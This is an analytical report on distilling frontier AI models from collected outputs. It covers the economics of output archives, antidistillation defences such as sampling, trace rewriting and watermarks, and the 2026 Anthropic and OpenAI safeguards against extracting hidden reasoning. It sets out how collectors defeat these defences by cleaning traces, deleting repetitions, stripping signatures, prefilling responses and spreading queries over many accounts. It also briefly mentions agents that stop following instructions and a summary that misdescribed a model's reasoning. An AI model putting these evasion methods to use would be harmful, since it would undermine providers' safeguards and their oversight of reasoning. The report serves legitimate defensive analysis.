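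The September cases partly support the opposite view. Xiaomi, Moonshot and DeepSeek all had requests from their own users and went to considerable trouble to get Claude's answers to them, so answers were apparently harder for them to get than prompts. A developer with few users may find prompts harder to get, and several of the accused companies also used Claude to produce problems. Zhipu, for example, had it write tasks, provide solutions and implement tests.

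CNAS and Anthropic emphasise that others can copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, but Lambert's account implies that tasks and tests collected from Claude would stay useful for longer than answers.

Stored sessions are less useful without the software they ran in, which may be why Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct its users' environments from the transcripts.

### How soon an open-weight model can replace the teacher

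Archived answers have an advantage only until an open-weight model becomes as good as the model that wrote them, because a developer can use the open-weight model as the teacher instead.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay with an index that combines several benchmarks. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Someone who started collecting Fable 5.1's outputs on the day it came out could therefore have switched to an open-weight model with a similar score about two months later.

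Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scores about 150 on that index, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released 147 days later, scores about 152. Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 155, and SCSP cites a comparison that puts Kimi K3 at 158. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but an open-weight model now performs about as well overall as each of the two Claude models MiniMax may have switched to.

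The delay is longer in some areas. In cybersecurity, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model performs at the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* finds a delay of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private figure may be the better guide to an archive's value, because people who collect outputs want more than high scores on published tests.

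Developers already use open-weight models as teachers. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the US company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling.

### What it costs to keep or replace an archive

Storing the collected text is almost free. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, as DeepSeek's R1 examples did on average, the total would be 65 billion tokens, or 260 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. Storing that much would cost $5.20 a month, assuming a monthly price of 2 cents per gigabyte. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange, the top of Lambert's range, the archive would fit on one ordinary hard drive and cost $26 a month to store online.

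Replacing the answers costs more, but the amount is still small for a company that trains large models. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, and excluding the charge for prompts, the original 65 billion tokens would have cost $650,000. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists an open-weight model that scores two points below Fable 5 on a common index, at 30 per cent of the price. At that ratio, replacing all the answers would cost $195,000. A developer that needed only R1's 800,000 examples would pay $12,000.

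Storage costs so little that developers have no financial reason to delete what they collect. They may have other reasons, because exchanges relayed from real customers contain names, company data and sometimes passwords. But low storage costs do not mean that anyone will use the archive. Once an open-weight model has caught up, using the old answers saves at most the $195,000, and the developer still has to filter out the bad ones.

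### If access ends

The best reason to stockpile outputs is that a developer may lose access to its teacher. While the API is available, the developer can collect newer answers from the same provider instead of relying on stored ones. If the provider closes it, the developer cannot get more, and an archive that looked redundant may become its only source of the teacher's answers.

Access could end in several ways, but not all of them make an archive valuable. When a provider retires a model, it usually sells a better one in its place, so the old outputs become rarer but not more useful. Bans have so far not fully cut off access. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

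Keeping the best models private could work better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Epoch AI also lists keeping models private as a reason distillation may fail to keep other developers close to the frontier. Collectors cannot archive outputs from a model they have never been able to query, so they can preserve only the last public generation, and those outputs become scarce only if the provider withdraws that generation too. Lambert thought in February that no leading company would soon risk giving up its API, because selling access is so basic to the business.

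A simple expected-value comparison shows what a stockpiler has to believe. Let q be the probability that access ends within the period, V the value of the archive if it does, C the cost of collecting it and S the cost of storing it. If the archive is worth nothing while newer outputs remain on sale, collecting outputs only to store them pays if

qV > C + S

For outputs the developer has already bought for another purpose, C is spent, and keeping them pays if qV > S.

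Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of losing access within two years. Collecting 13 million exchanges costs $650,000, as above, and storing them for two years costs $125. The table covers two values of V. In the first, an open-weight model can replace the answers for $195,000. In the second, no model can replace them, and the developer would have to pay human experts $50 per answer for the most useful 1 per cent, or 130,000 answers.

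| Substitute if access ends | V | qV | Collecting only to store | Keeping outputs already bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | $195,000 | $39,000 | loses about $611,000 | gains about $39,000 |
| Human experts | $6.5 million | $1.3 million | gains about $650,000 | gains about $1.3 million |

Under these assumptions, keeping old outputs makes sense in both cases, and buying outputs only to store them makes sense if V is above about $3.25 million. Fraud could lower that threshold, because Anthropic says the networks behind these campaigns often use stolen credit cards and API keys. A collector paying a tenth of the normal price would need V to exceed only about $325,000, which is still more than it would cost to generate replacement answers with an open-weight model.

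The high value would not last long, because it assumes that no open-weight model has caught up. If access ends a year from now, an archive collected today will be a year old, and open-weight models usually catch up within two to ten months. A developer that wanted to be prepared throughout the two years would have to keep replacing its archive. Buying a new one every six months would cost $2.6 million in total, and the last one would have to be worth $13 million for the developer to break even. Few developers would spend this much on outputs they did not intend to use. But a developer that regularly collects outputs for immediate training builds up a recent archive anyway and pays only for storage.

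These calculations treat the loss of access and the progress of open-weight models as independent, but they may not be. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and Anthropic accuses all three of copying Claude. If they rely heavily on Claude's outputs, losing access would also slow their next models, so the replacement for an archive would arrive later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, also think distillation plausibly has a significant influence on what Chinese models can do.

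An archive is therefore worth most if CNAS is right about how much distillation contributes. If Beren is right, losing access would do little harm, so the archive would have little to make up for. Even if CNAS is right, the archive could stay ahead of open-weight models for only a limited time. Amazon's Ergo is about six months behind the best closed models, and a ban on Chinese customers would not slow Amazon down. As long as US companies publish models of that quality, old outputs would probably give their owner an advantage for months, and for longer in subjects where open-weight models are weakest.

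Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that a permanent loss of access would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent AI companies more than large technology groups such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have data from their own devices and video services. The independent companies would therefore have the most use for an old archive, but would have less computing power to train on it.

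## Altering outputs so that they train other models badly

Banning an account or retiring a model doesn't affect outputs that a customer has already saved. But if the provider alters an output before sending it, every copy stays altered and could still spoil a training run years later. Researchers have proposed several such alterations, mostly for reasoning traces. Providers now hide those traces, so the proposals matter mainly as a way to show customers the reasoning again without helping rivals.

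### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes which token the teacher picks at each step. It favours tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability but which would make a student worse if it trained on them. The provider can't know which student a collector will train, so it uses a stand-in called a proxy student, which can be any small open-weight model.

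The provider prepares the proxy once. It measures the proxy's loss on a set of reasoning traces; the loss is high when the proxy predicts the traces badly. It then computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters θ would raise that loss fastest. Moving the parameters along g makes the proxy worse at reasoning.

For each token v that the teacher might write next, the provider needs to know how far training on v would push the proxy along g. One small training step on v moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(v; θ), so the answer is the inner product

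⟨ g, ∇ log p(v; θ) ⟩

which is positive if the step raises the loss. Computing this separately for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text, would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead make two copies of the proxy, moving one a small distance ε along g and the other the same distance the opposite way. They then compare the probabilities that the two copies give:

Δ(v) = [ log p(v; θ + εg) − log p(v; θ − εg) ] / 2ε

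For small ε this nearly equals the inner product, and running each copy once gives the value for the whole vocabulary. In effect, the method favours tokens that the worse copy finds more likely than the better copy does. The teacher picks token v with a probability proportional to

exp( log p_T(v) / τ + λΔ(v) )

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature (a higher value makes the choice more random) and λ sets the strength of the alteration.

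Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60 per cent and "thus" 40 per cent. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 0.7 for "thus", the probabilities become about 43 and 57 per cent. A nonsensical token that started at 0.01 per cent would stay near 0.01 per cent with the same boost, so the text should remain readable at moderate strength.

The two copies of the proxy have to run for every token the teacher writes. With a proxy about half the teacher's size, this doubles the computation, though a smaller proxy would need less.

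In Savani and colleagues' main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter teacher wrote solutions to GSM8K problems for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. An alteration that lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90 to 89 per cent lowered the student's from 65 to 56. Making the teacher's choices more random lowered its own accuracy by the same amount but did not lower the student's. But when the alteration was strong enough to make the student score worse than it did without any distillation, the teacher's accuracy fell to about 70 per cent, which few paying customers would accept.

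During training, the student's loss fell on the altered text but rose on other problems, so a collector who watched only the training loss would see nothing wrong.

### Rewriting the reasoning before it is sent

A provider can also leave the teacher model unchanged and have a second model rewrite its reasoning. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for the rewriting instruction that would most damage student models. One model proposed instructions, another rewrote 100 solutions under each, and the researchers trained small proxy students on the results to measure the damage. The most damaging instruction was to use an esoteric, densely technical vocabulary.

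A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 74.9 per cent on GSM8K after training on original traces and 13.6 per cent after training on rewritten ones. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student fell from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent, not much above the 5.2 per cent it reached when trained on final answers alone. Rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy from 88.8 to 91.6 per cent by correcting some of its mistakes.

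However, the rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the teacher only 7 billion. The provider of a frontier model has no rewriter that much stronger than its own product. With a rewriter of the teacher's size, the teacher kept almost all its accuracy, but the Llama student lost 27.5 points instead of 49.1, which is still a large effect. Telling the teacher to use the obscure style from the start hardly affected the student, so the instruction alone can't explain the harm. The larger rewriter may have followed the instruction more thoroughly, or made some of the steps less clear.

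Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, wanted the reasoning to stay useful to people. Their method, PART, first removes the remarks that models make to themselves, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These carry little information, but they have a large influence on training because students find them hard to predict. When the text contains token y, the squared size of the training signal at that point is

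Σ p(v)² + 1 − 2p(y)

where p is the student's probability and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the student considers only two tokens possible and expects one of them with 95 per cent probability, this comes to 0.005 when the text contains the expected token and 1.805 when it contains the other.

PART then moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the working that supports it. People are used to reading a lemma before its proof, but a model that learns this order has to state each conclusion before doing the calculation, which it often can't do.

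A student with 32 billion parameters scored 54.17 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on the original traces and 46.88 per cent after training on PART's versions. The difference is about two problems out of 30, although Ding and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. Across four tests in mathematics, science and programming, this student lost 6.1 points on average, and smaller students lost between 6.5 and 11.1.

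These effects are far smaller than those of trace rewriting, but PART needs little extra computation. A rewriter with 1.5 billion parameters can reorder the traces while adding only about 4 per cent to the computation of a large reasoning model. In a survey of 31 readers, most found the reordered traces about as informative as the originals.

### Changing the style for suspected collectors

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, avoid using a second model. They had a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model answer 200 problems twice, once normally and once in a chosen style, and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The average difference between the two sets, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v̂ that stands for the style. As the model writes, they change each activation x to

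x + α‖x‖v̂

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and α sets the strength. This pushes the model towards the style with almost no extra computation.

The system uses four styles: informal thinking aloud, an irrelevant digression, a wrong approach that the model later abandons, and heavy jargon. It switches between them at random so that a collector can't easily learn to recognise one pattern. On two mathematics tests, the accuracy of students trained on the mixture fell by about 6 to 12 per cent.

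The provider would send the altered text only to customers it suspects of distillation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay prefer this to banning them, because a banned collector opens a new account instead of continuing to pay for bad data. But the provider has to identify nearly all the collector's accounts. Student models did clearly worse only when at least three-quarters of their training responses were altered, and at half or less they did about as well as with clean text. An archive that a collector built up through many accounts, or partly before the provider grew suspicious, might therefore be usable as it is. And an honest customer whom the provider suspected by mistake would receive digressions and dead ends without being told.

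### Cleaning a stored copy

The provider can't improve an alteration after it sends the text, but the collector can keep studying the stored copy and try new cleaning methods as they appear. The alteration has to last only as long as the outputs are worth training on, which may be months. This is the provider's one advantage, and it doesn't help if a cleaning method already exists.

Such a method exists for stylistic corruption. Ngo and Chattopadhyay first tried DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model, which left the damage in place. They then told an ordinary open-weight model with 14 billion parameters to rewrite the altered text in a plain tone, keeping every fact, calculation and step and deleting anything irrelevant. They did not mention the four styles. Students learned well from the cleaned text. Three of the styles even became easier to learn from than before, apparently because the altered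 responses were long and contained more detail for the cleaning model to keep.

Ma and colleagues report that their rewritten traces withstand cleaning. Paraphrasing the traces made the students even worse, as did a training method that gives extra weight to the most informative steps. But their paraphraser was also an older tool that works on single sentences, so the test doesn't show what a strong language model could recover. A good model could plainly restate any steps the rewriter had only made obscure, but it would have to reconstruct any the rewriter had removed, as it does when rebuilding traces from summaries. PART should be easier to undo. Ding and colleagues deliberately kept the information, so a model would mainly have to move the conclusions back to after the working.

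A more obvious weakness of antidistillation sampling is that it often makes the teacher repeat itself. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues exploited this in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), using the same models as Savani and colleagues and 5,231 of the same problems. They deleted the repeated passages before training the student, which required no knowledge of the defence. The student then scored higher than it would have without distillation at every defence strength that left the teacher at least 70 per cent accurate. Before the deletions, the strongest of these settings had pushed the student below its score without distillation.

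Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without first stating what the collector is able to do. They propose describing a collector by three things:

- the query budget Q, which is the number of requests the collector can make
- the data budget D, which is the number of different prompts it has
- the interface profile P, which covers what the API lets it send and what it returns

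Anything the collector does on its own computers is treated as unrestricted, because the provider can't prevent it. Most earlier evaluations assumed that Q equals D, meaning that the collector asks each question once and trains on the answer it gets.

Relaxing these assumptions weakened the defence further. When the collector could make twice as many requests as it had prompts, and used the extra ones to repeat questions the teacher had got wrong, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. This number of requests is modest, because an honest customer who received degraded answers would also ask again. Where the API let the collector choose how a response began, starting every response with the word "First" added about five more points.

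Both of these methods require querying the teacher, so someone who has only an archive can't use them. Q, D and P therefore stay at their values from the day access ended. A collector who saved several answers to each question can still pick out the correct ones later. The cleaning that doesn't need the teacher has no such limit, and it becomes more effective as cleaning models improve.

Some providers already make such alterations. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Anthropic's coding tool showing that the API could insert fake tool definitions into a session's instructions.

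### Defences against a collector who does no cleaning

Simpler alterations can fail even when the collector trains on the text without changing it. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine versions of four alterations: paraphrasing, replacing some responses with deliberately wrong ones, cutting responses short and removing the reasoning. The tests used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and 10,000 prompts. The table gives the strongest version of each alteration, with scores in per cent on MATH500 and on HumanEval+, a programming test. The last column shows what customers lose under each defence.

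| Defence | Student, MATH500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Teacher, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Free paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 30 per cent wrong responses | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Responses cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Code is hard to protect in this way, perhaps because a working program already shows how to solve the problem. When 30 per cent of responses were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell by 18 points for its customers, while the student's fell by about one.

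The teacher's fall to 12.6 per cent is odd, because deleting the working after the teacher has finished shouldn't change its answer. The deletion may also have removed or garbled many answers. If so, the student trained on worse data than the label suggests, and hiding the reasoning alone would have a smaller effect.

Jiang concludes that rewording a correct answer without changing its meaning preserves its value for training. That seems to contradict Ma's and Ding's results, but Jiang's paraphraser was designed only to vary the wording, whereas Ma's and Ding's rewriters targeted features that students depend on, such as clear steps and conclusions in the right order. Jiang also tested only one pair of models, both from the same family, and left out antidistillation sampling. The student was already capable before distillation, and none of the ten experiments measured its performance without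 distillation. It may have learned so little from the teacher that most defences had little to prevent.

### After reinforcement learning

A collector who can't clean the text may still be able to overcome the damage through training. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths to a small Qwen2.5 teacher, which lowered its accuracy to 10, 30 and 86 per cent below its normal level. They then trained an even smaller 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on the teacher's outputs.

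After distillation alone, the altered traces made the student perform worse, as the defence intends. But after reinforcement learning, the students trained on traces with low or mild alteration scored almost the same as the one trained on normal traces, and better than a student that had only had reinforcement learning. The strongest alteration did lasting harm to the student, but it also made the teacher so bad that its answers were of little use to anyone. Javaheri and colleagues think even the lowest setting would reduce the teacher's accuracy too much for a provider to deploy it.

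The experiment is weak because this student gained very little from distillation in the first place. Averaged over three tests, it scored 41.6 per cent with normal traces followed by reinforcement learning and 40.3 per cent with reinforcement learning alone. A lasting effect would have been hard to detect when the student had only 1.3 points to lose. The Llama student that gained six points from distillation in their other experiments would have made a better test. The result does show that reinforcement learning can repair the damage from mild alteration, so a collector with enough computing power risks little by using such text.

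The other three methods might fare better, but their inventors measured students only after supervised fine-tuning. Ma's Llama student still solved 8.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems, which gives reinforcement learning enough correct attempts to build on. It is unknown whether that student would end up ahead of one that had never used the archive, which is the test of whether the defence has made the archive worthless.

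### Signatures that pass into the student

Watermarks and fingerprints leave the outputs useful for training, but allow the provider to show later that a model was trained on them.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a common watermark that divides the vocabulary in two before the model generates each token. A function takes a secret key and the last few tokens and returns a "green list", an apparently random selection that contains a fixed share γ of all tokens. The provider raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so they make up more than γ of the text. A student model trained on the text learns a weaker form of this preference.

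To test a suspect model, the provider gives it n passages and measures g, the average probability that the next token is green. If the model's behaviour is independent of the key, g should be close to γ. The chance that such a model would score g or higher is at most

p = exp( −2n(g − γ)² )

If γ is 0.5 and the suspect's g is 0.52, p is 0.45 with 1,000 passages, which is inconclusive, and 0.0003 with 10,000. The provider can read the probabilities directly if the suspect is an open-weight model. Otherwise, the provider has to sample one token after each passage and count the green tokens.

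A watermark strong enough to reach the student usually makes the teacher's text noticeably worse. Xu and colleagues reduce this cost by adapting antidistillation sampling. They use a proxy student again, but choose tokens that would make it prefer green lists, and change the teacher's score for token v in proportion to

q(v)(1 − L) if v is green, and −q(v)L if it is not

where q(v) is the proxy's probability for v and L is the total probability it gives to green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token that the proxy expects with 40 per cent probability gets a boost of 0.2, while one at 0.1 per cent gets 0.0005. The ordinary watermark boosts both equally, and so wastes much of its effect on tokens that nobody would write. At the same teacher accuracy on GSM8K, the new method lowered p from 0.09 to 0.01.

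A value of 0.01 is still weak grounds for an accusation, because a provider that tested 100 innocent models could expect up to one of them to score that high. The provider would need more passages or a stronger signature to justify one.

Ma and colleagues use a signature that is easier to check. Their rewriter hides a meaningless statement, such as "x137 = 666", in 10 per cent of the traces. The provider later prompts the suspect model with "x137 =" and checks whether it continues with 666. With 20 prompts, they detected the signature in 99 to 100 per cent of trials on three student models. With five prompts, they detected it in 98 to 100 per cent of trials on two of the students but in only 55 per cent on the third. The false-alarm rate on models that had not seen the traces was zero, except for 2 per cent on one model with 20 prompts.

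These rates come from 100 trials per model, and zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The trials repeated the test on the same few models, so they can't show how often other models not trained on marked outputs would give the secret answer. The risk of a false accusation would grow if marked outputs reached the public web, as session logs already have. A developer who had never queried the provider might then scrape them and train a model that completes the phrase.

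PART leaves its own trace, because text without "Hmm" and "Wait" is unusual for a reasoning model. Ding and colleagues report that counting such words identified 88.3 per cent of cases with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But a model trained on any other source of reasoning without these words would look similar, so the method can't identify the provider.

### Removing a signature

A green-list watermark depends on the exact sequence of tokens, so rewording the text before training should weaken it. Javaheri and colleagues note that signatures based on subtle patterns in text are known to break under rephrasing. A collector who uses an expander to write new traces from stored summaries already rewords all of the text in the process.

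Ma's hidden statement survived the three cleaning methods its inventors tried: paraphrasing the traces, deleting the tokens around every equals sign, and using a distillation method designed to remove statistical watermarks. They could still detect the signature each time, while the student's accuracy fell. Paraphrasing even made detection easier.

However, they used the same older paraphraser here as in their other tests. The cleaning instruction that defeated stylistic corruption was for a strong model to delete anything irrelevant to the answer, and "x137 = 666" is irrelevant to almost every problem. Such a model would probably remove many of the statements even if it had no information about the signature. A provider could choose a phrase that fits the subject better, but models that were not trained on its outputs would then be more likely to produce the phrase by chance.

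Further training may also erase a signature. Ma and colleagues tested students only after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't specifically train a model to forget an unrelated phrase, so the hidden statement might last. A slight preference for green tokens seems more fragile, because it alters the probabilities of every word the model writes, and any later training changes those probabilities.

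If a signature does survive, it suits stored outputs well, because a provider that has kept the key or the phrase can test a model released years after the outputs were collected. But the provider can't add a signature to outputs it has already sent, and it has to be able to query the suspect model. A company that uses its model only internally never has to allow those queries.

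## Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes to API access in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly tried to stop collectors from getting hidden reasoning, instead of making the text they send less useful to them. In the summer of 2026, outsiders got both companies' models to write out encrypted reasoning. Anthropic described its measures on 12 October and OpenAI followed on 20 November. Both now restrict when a model can use the reasoning a customer sends back, screen requests for attempts to extract it, and ban groups of accounts. These measures affect what people can collect or decrypt from now on, but not the readable text they already have.

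### Limits on reusing encrypted reasoning

Until recently, a customer's program could change the earlier conversation when returning encrypted reasoning blocks, and Claude would still read the blocks. Distillation campaigns commonly used such changes to get at the reasoning, according to Anthropic's developer help article *Preserved thinking*. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that originally preceded it. If anything differs, the API returns an error or, if the customer chooses, drops the block and lets Claude answer without it.

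Anthropic first applied this rule to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it had seen the most distillation among new accounts. It extended the rule to every account for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to its *Release notes*.

Anthropic also lets only Fable 5.1 and newer models read Fable 5.1's blocks, so a collector can't take them to an older model with weaker safeguards. Blocks from several recent models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one, such as another account in the same organisation. Green's test in May, in which a model read a block moved from a different account, should fail with these models.

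The account rule protects customers as well as Anthropic. A stranger who copies a reasoning block from a published session log can't get Claude to read it from another account, so any password in it is safer. The rule also makes it harder for a collector to move saved transcripts to a new account after a ban.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a developer guide with the same title as the help article, describes another check. The API can ignore a block if a different account produced it and that account is no longer in good standing. A ban can therefore make a collector's stored blocks useless. Blocks from before the summer's fixes don't record which account produced them, according to Panfilov and colleagues, so the check probably doesn't work on those.

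Honest developers also edit conversations, for example by shortening old messages to save space, inserting reminders partway through a task or changing the tools a model can use. These developers now have to rewrite their programs or lose the reasoning. Anthropic charges for hidden reasoning, so if the API drops a customer's reasoning blocks, the customer may pay again for Claude to work out the same approach. A company that moves to a different cloud platform can also lose its stored reasoning.

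Anthropic offers its own feature for shortening conversations and a way to change tools without editing earlier messages, both still in beta. Customers who leave conversations unedited also get cheaper and faster responses, because the API can more often reuse its work on the earlier text.

Anthropic tells developers who remove a password or personal data from a conversation to also remove every reasoning block after the point where that information first appeared. Doing this would have prevented many of the secrets that Panfilov's team found from appearing in the published logs, but Claude then has to continue without that reasoning.

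### Anthropic's classifiers, charges and bans

Anthropic also screens requests with classifiers, models that judge whether a request is an attempt to recover protected reasoning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), they work in two stages and have a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, meaning that they wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. This rate does not measure how many extraction attempts they catch.

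Even a rate this low can produce many mistakes, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, the classifiers catch 90 per cent of attempts, and the false-positive rate is exactly 0.1 per cent. The classifiers would then block 900 extraction attempts and 999 legitimate requests out of every million requests, so more than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

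Mistakes also add up over a long task. At the same rate, an AI agent that makes 500 requests would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. In practice, the errors probably fall mostly on customers whose normal work resembles extraction, such as those who study how models reason, so most other customers would never notice the classifiers.

On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds. For distillation, it charges only in categories where the false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. The charges make repeated attempts more expensive, but have little effect on networks that pay with stolen cards. Honest customers also have to pay when Anthropic blocks their requests by mistake.

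Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning face stricter usage limits and possible bans. Anthropic says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. The speed is more informative than the number because collectors can easily replace banned accounts. In February, Anthropic described one proxy network (a service that resells access to AI models) that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that bans by individual companies can't solve this problem. Proxy services earn money from each use, so they will keep opening accounts as long as doing so is profitable and carries little legal risk.

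### The reported fall of 90 to 99 per cent

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a more specific version, that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower. The figure therefore covers reasoning and doesn't show a similar fall in the ordinary answers that collectors buy and save.

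The figure is also Anthropic's own estimate for its own platform. It would exclude any extraction that Anthropic fails to recognise, and might exclude extraction through third-party cloud platforms, which the proxy networks also use. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic also says that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round all the new measures together, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

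Even a 99 per cent reduction could leave collectors with a useful number of outputs. Alibaba's campaign, which mainly sought Claude's reasoning, involved 151 million exchanges. One per cent of that is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. A 90 per cent reduction would leave about 15 million. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the collector obtains, so either reduction should weaken the student model somewhat. But a collector that chose its prompts carefully might still get enough to train on.

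### OpenAI's safeguards and its internal test

OpenAI has made similar changes. From GPT-6.2 on, its API ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards any reasoning that follows an edited message. It also prevents older, less protected models from reading a newer model's reasoning. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the other safeguards in detail. OpenAI uses past successful attacks to train its models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check both the customer's input and the model's output, including anything the model sends to outside tools, because its reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

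OpenAI tested the safeguards by having six AI models try to extract reasoning. The attacking models could adapt to the replies they received, but had only the information available to an outside user. The table shows their average success rate.

| Reasoning the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% |
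| From the current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These figures show how often attacks worked in a test, whereas Anthropic's figure estimates how much reasoning real collectors obtained, so the two can't be compared directly. Collectors could obtain less because they gave up or went elsewhere, even if attacks worked as often as before. They could also make up for a lower success rate by attacking more often.

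The success rate of attacks on earlier reasoning fell 270-fold, from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent. But protection depends on the weakest point, so the higher success rate for each model is a better measure. That rate fell 60-fold, from 54.0 to 0.9 per cent. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker would need about 111 tries for each success, up from about two. An attacker with enough accounts could still do this, but every failed attempt gives OpenAI another chance to detect the campaign.

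The comparison changes both the model and the safeguards, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A test with AI attackers also can't show how well the safeguards would hold up against a team of people working for months. OpenAI has begun applying some of the improvements to the older GPT-6 Astra.

日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI did not report how often legitimate requests were wrongly stopped. The result is hard to judge without that figure, because a model that refused every request would score zero in the same test.

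To find campaigns spread over many accounts, OpenAI looks for connections between requests and accounts, then acts against the whole group at once. This affects between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week. The number rose sharply over the summer, which could reflect better detection, more collection of outputs or both. OpenAI also shares signs of these campaigns with other AI companies.

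Developers who use OpenAI's API face much the same problems as those who use Anthropic's. If their software shortens a tool's result or replaces old messages with a summary, the model loses the reasoning that came after the change and has to redo it. Answers then take longer and cost more, and may be worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without changing earlier parts, and provides a tool that shortens the conversation without losing the reasoning that follows.

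### Less visible reasoning

O'Shei objects to treating a model's reasoning as the provider's secret, because customers pay for it and need it to trace what an agent did on a complicated task. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a customer may notice only after the agent has deleted something important.

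Both companies already hid the full reasoning traces, so the 2026 changes did not create this problem, but they closed the unofficial ways of reading the traces. Customers can still read reasoning summaries, and providers can monitor the reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes automatic checks that can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review when GPT-6 Astra works as an agent. These checks help, but customers have to trust OpenAI to decide what counts as a problem.

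Outside safety researchers also lose a way to check whether summaries describe a model's reasoning accurately. Panfilov's team was able to show that a summary misdescribed Claude's reasoning on a geometry problem only because it had recovered the full trace. A provider could give selected researchers full traces under a confidentiality agreement, but the provider would then decide who could check its models.

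### Identity checks, regional limits and rate limits

Other restrictions limit who can buy outputs and how quickly. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February, it strengthened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

OpenAI restricts some specialised models to organisations it has approved. For example, only approved organisations can use GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, and only for internal work. Since 20 November, companies have also needed OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models. Companies that only build a model into their own app don't need this approval.

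Identity checks and regional limits can reduce collection by anyone unwilling to use a false identity or a proxy service. The campaigns Anthropic has disclosed used both, so these limits mainly made access more expensive and less dependable.

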